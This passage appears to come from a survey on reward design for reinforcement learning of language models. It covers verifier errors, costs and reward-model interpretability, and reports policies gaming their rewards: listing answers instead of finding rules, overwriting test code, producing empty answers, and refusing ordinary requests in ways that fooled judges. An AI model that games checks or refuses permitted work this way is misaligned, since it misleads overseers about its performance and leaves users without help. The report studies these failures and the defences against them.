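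J also changes as the policy learns. When the verifier accepted nearby answers on both sides of the correct one, the false positive rate rose to almost 100 percent within about 50 steps. With nearly every rollout rewarded, J was close to zero, and the policy had almost nothing left to learn from.

These experiments used a simple task, small models and planted errors, and real verifiers can have several weaknesses at once. The experiments show that a low initial error rate does not guarantee safety, but they do not measure how often natural errors lead to collapse.

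### Why the reward does not reveal the problem

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50 to 80 percent while q rises from 20 to 60 percent, the reward goes up but the share of correct responses falls from 40 to 32 percent.

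Wrong responses that the reward accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted responses, so training tends to favour them more strongly the more common they are. This tendency can be stronger or weaker depending on whether changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. In a small simulation, accuracy rose throughout when errors began as 10 percent of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30 percent, and fell from the start when they began at 50 percent.

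Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. Two training runs can have the same prompts, responses and verdicts even if half the accepted answers are wrong in only one of them. Training proceeds identically in both, so the monitor cannot tell them apart. The proof doesn't apply to a monitor with other information about correctness, such as a person who can read and judge the answers.

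### Rules that policies exploited

Rule-based rewards are also vulnerable when they test a stand-in for what developers want. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and must find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "eastbound trains have a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any pattern.

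To detect answers that list train names instead of stating a rule, the team renamed the trains and their cars and applied the model's answer to the renamed puzzle. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. On 250 of the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Nano gave 184 answers (74 percent) that passed only the original check. None of the models thought to have been trained without RLVR gave such answers.

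The comparison between models is suggestive, but OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, and two Olmo models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut either. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, once with the original checker and once with the renamed puzzles. With the original checker, the two scores separated at about step 250 and were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. Both checkers were programs, so the difference in results came from what each program tested.

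Policies can also exploit a test suite by altering the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which the policy could overwrite its own test code. Two of eight models learned to do so. Khalifa's team also fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained this kind of hacking. Two of these models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

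Other faulty rules did little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for example, the policy did not learn to exploit the leaky Python tests. One likely reason is that each test suite missed different cases, so no single habit could exploit them all. Listing the trains, by contrast, works on every puzzle and is easier than finding the pattern.

### Learned evaluators that held up, and some that only seemed to

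Language-model judges can be much easier to fool than an answer check. Gupta and Joshi report that very short answers with no useful content raised the average false positive rate to 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1. Learned evaluators can also err by rejecting correct answers. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, rejected 39.2 percent of correct answers and accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong ones.

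A weakness in the judge doesn't always lead to a collapse. Of ten training runs covered by the survey, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and five did not. In another study, policies exploited six of eight biases planted in a judge, but not the other two. A fairly accurate judge can also be good enough. Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90 percent of the passing results, but the smaller one was less precise. Each judge was used in only one run, but the final measurement came from running the programs rather than from another judge.

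Without such an independent measurement, a judge can seem to have resisted exploitation when it has not. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge to score responses to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others learned from the reference judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. They then trained policies using the small judges' scores as rewards and had the reference judge score the policies' responses.

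Policies exploited every non-reasoning judge. Their training reward approached the maximum, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Making the non-reasoning judge larger, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising along with the training reward, so training appeared to succeed.

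When the team read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to fool the reference judge as well. In more than 100 examples, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused ordinary requests and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The method also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave this policy a score of 89.6 percent, above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

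Liu and colleagues tried several remedies:

- A KL penalty did not stop policies from exploiting the judges that did not reason.
- Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the reference judge made it more accurate, but policies still exploited it.
- Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn about this particular trick did not make it detect the trick.

Agreement with the reference judge again predicted training results poorly. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, or 89.7 with rubrics, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet only training with the reasoning judge led to high scores from the reference judge. Reasoning judges trained without the reference judge's reasoning did not lead to such scores. A plausible explanation is that the 4-billion-parameter judge learned the reference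 judge's errors along with its reasoning, so responses that fooled it also fooled the reference judge.

The argument for rules is therefore strongest for a strict answer check on questions with one short answer, where false positives are rare and hard to trigger. It is much weaker for a rule that tests a proxy. Even such a rule can have a practical advantage, though. A stricter program automatically exposed the shortcut in the train puzzles, whereas two strong judges missed the trick that Liu and colleagues found by reading the responses.

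### Defences and what researchers tested them on

Researchers have tested most defences against only one kind of error. The table gives examples from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Defence | Tested against | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the update for known error rates | Correct answers rejected because of their format | Score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it | Failed when wrong reference answers matched the model's own mistakes |
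| Fine-tune the judge on answers that fooled it | Nearly empty answers | Prevented all eight collapses seen without it | A new search found answers that the judge accepted 8.75 to 31% of the time |
| Close loopholes in the graders of tool-using agents | Attempts to exploit the grader | Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8% | Mostly tested in evaluation, not training |
| Reduce the advantage of rollouts whose internal activity resembles cheating | Overwriting the evaluator | Cheating fell from 99.9 to 24.9% | Needs access to the model's internals |
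| Combine several judges | Errors that judges share | Mixed | Not tested in training |

Combining judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In one study in the survey, nine strong judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

Developers can also look for errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier by fuzzing, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to find faults. Fuzzing is suited to finding mistakes in a rule's code, such as accepting printed output as proof that a program works. It can find only the faults that its inputs trigger, and a policy may produce outputs that the fuzzer did not try.

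Another defence uses a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it once every ten steps was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every other step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger, which the faulty verifier rewarded, but learned from the trusted verifier to combine it with correct reasoning.

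Moya and colleagues instead audit individual accepted responses to see whether they are really correct, then correct the update to make the audited errors less likely. They remove any part of the correction that would directly slow the rise in acceptance, so that under the conditions of their proof, probability moves from accepted errors to correct responses.

One experiment tested audits of accepted responses on Qwen2-0.5B, using a task that required replacing a series of digits and a verifier that checked only the last two. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent of responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised correctness to 97.2 percent, and auditing about a quarter of them raised it to 95.2 percent. The audits were always right and all the errors were of a simple kind, so the method may need more audits on realistic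 tasks.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Manual audits are also hard to scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training produced more than five million rollouts, and even a small fraction would be too many to check by hand.

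## What each kind of reward costs in labels and computing

At one minute each, grading DeepSeek-R1-Zero's five million rollouts by hand would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. Developers therefore pay for human work they can reuse, such as preference labels, reference answers or written criteria, and have a program or model apply it to the rollouts. They also pay for the computing this takes and for updates as the policy changes.

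| Reward | Human labels | Answers or tests | Writing and upkeep | Computing per rollout | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | None | None | A short program | Almost none | Very little |
| Answer match | None | One answer per prompt | Rules for comparing answers | Almost none | Harder problems |
| Code tests | None | Tests for every task | A safe place to run code | Running the program | Harder tasks, closing loopholes |
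| Model verifier | Some, to check it | One answer per prompt | Instructions for the model | One model call | Retraining if the policy exploits it |
| Fact checker | Some, to check it | Documents to search | Several connected steps | Several model calls and searches | Repairs if the policy exploits it |
| Rubric | Some, to check the judge | Optional | Criteria, often for every prompt | One or more model calls | New criteria |
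| Preference reward model | Thousands to millions of pairs | None | Instructions for labellers | One pass through the model | New pairs and retraining |

### Rules need annotation too

The argument that rules need no annotation holds for a format check, but an answer match needs a stored answer for every prompt, and a test suite needs inputs with expected outputs. Somebody had to produce these, even if the developer gets them free with a collection of exam questions. Unlike a preference label, a stored answer doesn't depend on any particular model's responses, so it can be used to score every rollout in every later run.

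Some stored answers and tests are wrong, and repairing them takes more work. A model can make the repairs with little human labor, but not reliably, as the defective replacement tests for software projects showed.

Tasks for agents, which use software over many steps, are especially expensive. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build such tasks. Several said a task with its grader usually costs $200 to $2,000, and one said $20,000 was possible but rare. The simulated software costs extra. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that labs pay about $20,000 for a copy of a website and reuse it for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a product such as Slack. The grader accounts for part of the expense because developers have to revise it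 many times to stop policies from exploiting it.

These prices are easier to understand next to the cost of computing. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens per rollout and a price of $15 per million tokens. On those assumptions, each task costs $480 in computing per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task would not be worthwhile if it made the reward less informative.

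The three work at Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also used the price customers paid for Grok 4, which is probably higher than a lab's own cost. Their figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast for a year later, and with the 100,000 tokens they reported at the time, five runs would cost $480. The argument is much weaker for a maths problem that takes a few thousand tokens to solve.

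### The falling price of AI labels

Preference labels can also come from a language model, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of labeling a pair of summaries at $0.67 for a human and $0.06 for an AI. The human figure assumes 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's price of about 11 cents per 50 words, and the AI figure assumes GPT-4 reads each pair twice, once in each order. Human raters liked summaries from the policy trained on AI labels as much as those from the policy trained on human labels.

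Newer figures come from three other projects. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, estimated what they paid for each human-annotated pair. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compares crowdworkers with GPT-5.2 on a simpler task, deciding whether short German comments were hostile to immigrants. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) gives prices for whole preference pairs. For synthetic pairs, the price includes generating both AI responses.

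| Source | What one label covers | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Choice between two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Liu and colleagues | Choice between two responses | $0.10–0.70 | – |
| Hakimi and colleagues | A comment, typically 14 words | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Choice between two responses | $1.30 | $0.01–0.02 |

The prices of human labels show no clear fall. The highest price is also old, because Banerjee and colleagues derived it from what another team had paid crowdworkers by 2022.

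AI labels have become much cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues' cost of $0.02 per pair of summaries covered writing both summaries and 32 separate judgments by a 32-billion-parameter model. That is at most $0.0006 per judgment, compared with almost $0.03 for each of GPT-4's two readings in the earlier estimate. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared human and synthetic preference pairs bought for the same amount of money. They trained three models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, directly on the pairs. At $1,000 or less, synthetic data did at least as well as human data every time, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 human pairs, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but never on summaries.

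The result depends heavily on the price of $1.30 per human-labelled pair. At the lowest price Liu and colleagues reported, the same 10,000 pairs would have cost $1,000. A language model also judged the trained models' responses, and it may have favoured those that resembled other models' writing.

Developers still buy human preference data, and Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract with a data company. He writes that leading labs still treat this data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that synthetic preferences work about as well. Liu and colleagues' work suggests one reason labs still value it. Careful human checking improved their reward model far more than filtering by language models alone did.

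### The price of expert criteria

Expert work costs far more than crowdwork. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for judging an AI system's notes on medical consultations. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average, which costs about $29.50 at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for the same cases at about $0.02 each.

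To test whether the model's rubrics were as good as the clinicians', the team used both kinds to rank ten notes for each case. With the first four versions of the system, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more closely (median rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.57) than rankings from a clinician's rubric and the model's (0.34 to 0.44). With the last three versions, the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other. By then the notes were better and harder to tell apart, which lowered the agreement between clinicians.

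Shah and colleagues used the rubrics only for evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues' training experiment on HealthBench is better evidence that a model can write rubrics in place of physicians, but the model needed a reference answer to match the physicians.

The price of a model-written rubric depends on how much the model has to read and write:

- *RubiCap* (2026) paid $0.013 per image for rubrics on image descriptions, including sample descriptions from two strong models. Human descriptions of the same images cost roughly $5 to $10 each.
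- *RULER* (2026) paid $0.066 per prompt for rubrics on drawings made with code, which included having Claude Opus 4.6 write an ideal drawing.
- *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) paid about $0.25 per rubric, because an agent first explored the software project. Without reusing stored input, the price would have been $1.16.

Another way to save expert time is to write one rubric for a whole task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria. A judge then applied these criteria throughout training on 79,000 questions, so more questions did not require more expert time. This suits a narrow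 task, but on varied medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic rubric did worse than a separate rubric for each question.

Bansal and colleagues combined the rubric with an automatic measure of search results. The combined reward varied between rollouts in 44 percent of groups, compared with 6.5 percent for a success-or-failure reward. A reward that takes more resources per rollout can therefore give more groups a training signal.

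### Cheap verifiers in medicine, law and finance

Once the rubrics exist, a judge has to apply them to every rollout. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this judge needs to be expensive. Three of the four researchers had also run the experiments with randomly flipped Python tests, but here they used the natural errors language models made when grading medical answers on the HealthBench benchmark and legal and financial answers on the PRBench benchmark.

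The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical tasks, and only the 8-billion-parameter model on the other tasks. The team screened 52 possible verifiers and chose 12 for training with GRPO, which took more than 11,000 H100 GPU-hours. It then graded the trained policies by averaging scores from three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it called the golden verifiers.

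The table shows results on a mixture of hard and ordinary medical tasks. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measured against the golden verifiers' verdicts. A dash means the team reported no completed run.

| Verifier used in training | Agreement (F1) | 8B policy (%) | 4B policy (%) | 1.7B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 33 | 38 | 29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 46 | – | – |
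| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 45 | 39 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 42 | 41 | 33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 37 | 36 | 26 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 34 | 17 | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 11 | 13 | 11 |

Grok 4.20 agreed less with the golden verifiers than GPT-OSS-20B did, but training with it produced a much better 8B policy. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap model with public weights, did almost as well as Grok.

Plesner and colleagues compared two low-cost ways to choose a verifier across all three subjects, using only the 8B policies. Always choosing Gemma 4 26B cut the grading cost by 98.8 percent relative to the golden verifiers. The resulting policies scored an average of 1.0 point below those trained with the best verifier for each comparison, and kept 95 percent of the available improvement. Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80 percent accuracy cut the cost by 99.7 percent, but the average gap was 2.7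 points. On the mixed medical tasks, the gap was 6.2 points and the policy got less than half of the available improvement.

Very weak verifiers made policies worse. LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were little better than chance, reduced the smallest policy's score from 29 to 3 percent and its responses from about 800 tokens to one. The failure of Qwen3 8B as a verifier is more worrying because its agreement was as high as Gemma 4 26B's. The 8B policy collapsed when Qwen3 8B was, in effect, judging itself. The 4B and 1.7B policies also ended far below their starting scores with this verifier, so self-judging cannot be the whole explanation. The team did not find the cause.

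On the mixed tasks, GPT-OSS-20B also left the two smaller policies slightly worse than before training, but it improved them on the hard tasks. The average savings and score gaps exclude these runs.

Grading with the golden verifiers was too expensive to use in training, so the study doesn't show that cheap verifiers train policies as well as the golden ones would. The gaps of 1 to 3 points are relative to the best verifier the team used in training. The team identified the two choices after seeing the results and did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds. All four researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data.

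The measurements also don't show whether the answers were better overall. On the legal and financial tasks, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every verifier. The golden verifiers graded against the same kind of rubric as the training verifiers, so they would miss any fault the rubrics didn't cover, such as the loss of accuracy that Mahmoud and colleagues found in longer responses.

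### A budget for 96,000 rollouts

A 100-step run in this study used 120 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, or 96,000 rollouts. The team measured the price of grading one response to each of a sample of medical tasks, which gives the following bill:

| Verifier | Price per 1,000 rollouts | Price for 96,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
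| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.08 | $8 |

Part of the difference arises because the golden verifiers graded one criterion per call and reasoned at more length, while the others graded up to three. But even when Opus graded three criteria per call in the screening test, it cost about 80 times as much as Gemma 4 26B, so most of the saving comes from the lower price per token. A developer could also run Gemma 4 26B on one H100 in about 14 hours, without paying for an outside service.

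The actual bill would probably be higher if responses grew during training. The estimate also excludes the cost of rubrics. The medical training set had 3,600 prompts, and at Shah and colleagues' price of $29.50, expert rubrics for all of them would cost $106,200. Rubrics at $0.02 each would cost $72. These figures are rough because the clinicians wrote their rubrics for a different task. With expert rubrics, replacing Opus with Gemma 4 26B would reduce the combined cost of rubrics and grading from about $119,000 to $106,000, or by 11 percent.

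If the developer reused the rubrics for a second run on the same prompts, however, grading would be the only cost of the reward, and the cheaper verifier would cut that cost by more than 99 percent.

### How the costs grow

Doubling the number of tasks roughly doubles the work of producing reference answers, tests and prompt-specific rubrics. A format check needs no extra work, and a general rubric or preference reward model can score responses to new prompts without new labels. But the reward model may be less reliable on those prompts, as the Rufus-Air team found with complex instructions.

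**The computing needed for scoring grows with the number of rollouts.** An answer match adds almost nothing per rollout. Learned evaluators add more, though often not much compared with the rest of training. Huang and colleagues' hybrid verifier increased training time by about a quarter, and in *Autorubric* (2026) a judge cost about $12 in total over 50 training steps. In the study of coding rubrics, judging a typical set of 15 submissions cost a third as much as writing the rubric, so judging becomes the larger expense after about 45 submissions. Fact checkers need a search and a verdict for each claim, so the computing they need also grows with the length of the answers.

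A preference reward model learns from responses by an earlier policy. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those examples, and Lee and colleagues warn that the reward model becomes stale. Developers can retrain it on new labels, and Lambert recommends labelling responses from the current family of models. Old preference data therefore becomes less useful over time, while a correct maths answer can still be used to check new responses.

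Lee and colleagues avoided retraining a reward model by having a language model rate each rollout directly. They compared this with training a reward model on labels from the same small language model, and human raters preferred the summaries from the policy trained on direct ratings 60 percent of the time. Direct rating saves the computing needed for retraining but uses more to score each rollout.

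Rubrics can also become outdated as the policy changes. The *RubiCap* team wrote theirs once and expected that rewriting them during training would take far more computing. *RubricEM* (2026) does write rubrics during training, using one call to write them for every eight calls to score rollouts. This adds only an eighth to the number of calls, although a call that writes a rubric may be longer than one that scores a response.

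A rule does not need retraining, but its tasks can become too easy. If a policy solves a problem 95 percent of the time, all eight rollouts in a group will succeed 66 percent of the time, and those groups provide no training signal. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the policy passes it about 70 percent of the time. Tasks that are too hard are also wasteful, so several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Even if stored answers stay correct, developers have to keep buying harder problems, which usually take more expert time to write and more computing to attempt.

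## Opacity: what can be read from a rule, a rubric or a reward model

Whatever a reward costs, developers also need to know what it favours. A common argument for rules is that anyone can read a short program, whereas nobody can read the billions of weights in a reward model. This argument runs together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Can a person read the criterion?
2. Can they predict the score of a new response without running the reward?
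3. Can they explain a score once they have it?
4. Can they foresee what a policy will learn from the reward?

A response can reach the correct number of minutes in half a day through two mistakes: "Half a day is 14 hours, and 14 × 60 = 720." If the reasoning is inside the required tags and 720 is in a box, a format check gives the response 1 for its layout, and a symbolic answer checker gives it 1 for its final answer. If a rubric has 5 points for the right answer and 3 for sound reasoning, a judge that notices the mistakes gives 5/8, or 0.625, and a judge that misses them gives 1. A scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, might give 1.2.

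| Reward | Reading the criterion | Predicting a new score | Explaining a score | Foreseeing what the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Easy | Easy | Easy | The layout, but not its side effects |
| Symbolic answer checker | Easy, apart from long parsing rules | Usually possible, except with unusual notation | Possible by tracing the program | More matching answers, by whatever method produces them |
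| Rubric judge | Easy for the criteria, hard for how the judge applies them | Roughly possible | Possible down to single criteria | More credited criteria, perhaps with faults that none of them covers |
| Scalar reward model | Not possible directly | Unreliable | Possible only in part, with special tools | Higher scores, for reasons that may be unknown |

Even a rule can be harder to predict than its description suggests. Huang and colleagues tested three checkers on the same science questions, and the checkers recognised very different shares of the correct answers because of details in how they extract and parse answers, which few users read.

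With the rubric, a developer can see that the judge credited the reasoning criterion, which shows where the grading went wrong but not why. The reward model's score of 1.2 doesn't even show whether the 14-hour half-day lowered it. If the developer corrected the reasoning and the score rose to 1.9, that would show the effect of this correction on this response, but not what the model generally rewards.

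### A readable rule can teach something unforeseen

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which an agent playing a simple game earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. Anyone could have read and understood the reward rule. But running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the rule could not determine which the agent would learn.

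Language models provide similar cases. The checker for the train puzzles was a readable program, but the policy learned to list trains by name. Shao and colleagues tested an even simpler reward, a coin flip, and it made a Qwen model much more accurate for reasons researchers still dispute.

The transparency of rules therefore makes it much easier to read the criterion and explain a score, but it helps much less in predicting the result of training, because what a policy learns also depends on the prompts and on its initial behavior. Readable rules are also easier to repair, as the corrected checker for the train puzzles showed, whereas a developer who finds a similar fault in a reward model has no line of code to change.

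### The words that reward models score highest and lowest

One way to find out what a reward model favours is to score every possible response, which is feasible if responses are one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma.

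Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data, so a model that learns to penalise hateful answers also learns to penalise the groups' names.

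The labellers probably did not intend some of the other patterns either. Common words scored higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models, and in five of them after the team accounted for how positive the words were. A few evasive answers, such as "depends", scored well both when the team asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst, so the scores for the two prompts were not simply opposites.

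This method gives complete predictions, but only for one-word responses. Llama's vocabulary already allows more than 16 billion two-token responses, so for longer ones the team used an optimization method that searches for high-scoring sequences. The search found similar patterns, but it isn't guaranteed to find the extremes. Policies also rarely write one-word answers, so a low score for a single word may have little effect on a two-page response that contains it.

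The "love" and "freedom" models were trained on the same preference data, so reading that data would not have revealed this difference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced it to the language models underlying the reward models. They trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher.

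The gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. More data reduced it, but it seemed to take about 100,000 preference pairs to bring the two close together. Even then, versions built on Qwen differed from both. Publishing every preference label therefore doesn't disclose everything that determines the scores.

### Splitting a score into contributions

Other tools look inside the reward model to explain a particular score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts several that researchers had developed for ordinary language models. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector, a long list of numbers. At the end, a linear layer multiplies this vector by fixed weights w and adds a constant b. If the weights also absorb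 a final rescaling step, the score splits into one contribution from each part:

$$r=w\cdot h_0+\sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell+w\cdot m_\ell\big)+b$$

Here h₀ is the vector before the first layer, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer ℓ add to it. For the half-day response, the last feed-forward part might contribute 0.9 of the 1.2. This would identify which part of the network produced most of the score, but not whether the score came from the right answer, the confident wording or something else.

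Nadaf applied the split to two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, ArmoRM and one from the Skywork family. In each of three categories of preference pairs, the last feed-forward part was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs. This suggests that the last layers determine the score.

Interventions gave different results. Nadaf replaced one part's output on one response with its output on the other response in the pair, and measured how much the final score changed. For a helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last feed-forward part had the largest contribution, 5.60, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward part's output changed the score by 30.31.

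Across all 64 parts, the rank correlation between the size of a contribution and the effect of the intervention averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. A value of 1 would mean that both methods ranked the parts identically. The split counts only what a part adds directly to the final sum, but an early part also affects what later layers compute from its output.

These correlations come from one preference pair per category, so their exact values mean little. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a larger study, supports the general finding. It compared the same kind of attribution with interventions in 41 language-model judges and found a correlation of 0.31. It also estimated that 82 percent of the effect studied was indirect, passing through later parts of the network. In Nadaf's tests, attribution took about 10 seconds per pair, compared with 30 minutes for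 a full set of interventions, but it is a poor guide to which parts a developer would have to change.

### Describing a reward in words

A developer can also treat the reward model as a black box and search for a written description that predicts its choices. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that trains a language model to write rubrics and rewards each rubric according to how closely a judge using it matches the reward model's preferences.

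One of the reward models was trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The rubrics for it ranked usable content, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and favoured accepting the user's premise over questioning it. A reward model for web pages ranked layout above function and gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons.

The rubrics for the chat reward model agreed with it on about 76 percent of new pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. This agreement doesn't show that the reward model computes its score from the rubrics' criteria. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing such a rubric and training on it would reliably remove an unwanted behaviour.

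Descriptions of a reward model still don't show which of its preferences a policy will pick up. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, study the policy instead. Their method, Obj-Disco, gives the same prompts to copies of the policy saved at several points in training. A language model reads the answers whose rewards are least well explained by the objectives chosen so far and proposes new ones, such as "increase response length". Obj-Disco selects the proposal that best explains the remaining differences in reward. It checks that language-model judges can score this objective consistently and that the objective follows a trend over training, then repeats the search. It produces a short list of weighted objectives.

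To test the lists, the team trained new policies on the discovered objectives and scored them with the original reward. The new policies consistently earned more than 90 percent of the original policy's average reward. This measure does not subtract what the policy earned before training, so it doesn't show that the lists explain 90 percent of what training changed. The result was more modest when people chose which of four responses most resembled the original policy's. They picked the Obj-Disco policy's response 36 percent of the time and the untrained model's 21 percent of the time.

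In one experiment, the team trained the same Llama policy on the same prompts with three open reward models, all intended to measure the general quality of dialogue:

| Reward model | Main objectives that Obj-Disco found |
|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | Factual accuracy, varied vocabulary, less explicit content |
| Skywork, 3B | Logical structure, empathy, refusing unethical requests |
| Skywork, 1B | Ambiguity on controversial topics, safety disclaimers |

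The difference between the two Skywork models matters to users because one policy learned to refuse and the other to hedge. Their scores alone would not have revealed this. Obj-Disco finds such differences only after some training, though a short trial run could give a warning before a longer one. It also requires saved copies of the policy, which outsiders rarely have.

Obj-Disco can miss serious problems. A policy trained with a reward model for helpfulness became more permissive about illegal acts. Obj-Disco found a harmful objective of this kind in 58.8 percent of 34 runs, while asking a language model once for a list of objectives never found one. In one case, the team replaced the harmful objective with its opposite and trained again, and ten further runs found nothing harmful. If the problem had still been as easy to find, the chance of ten misses in a row would have been about 0.01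 percent, so the repair probably worked.

### Rewards designed to be readable

Instead of recovering a description afterwards, developers can build the reward from readable parts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, began with the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document about how they should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty. The experiments used 89 of them, mostly those on which the responses differed enough to be informative. The reward is a weighted sum:

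$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{89}\beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

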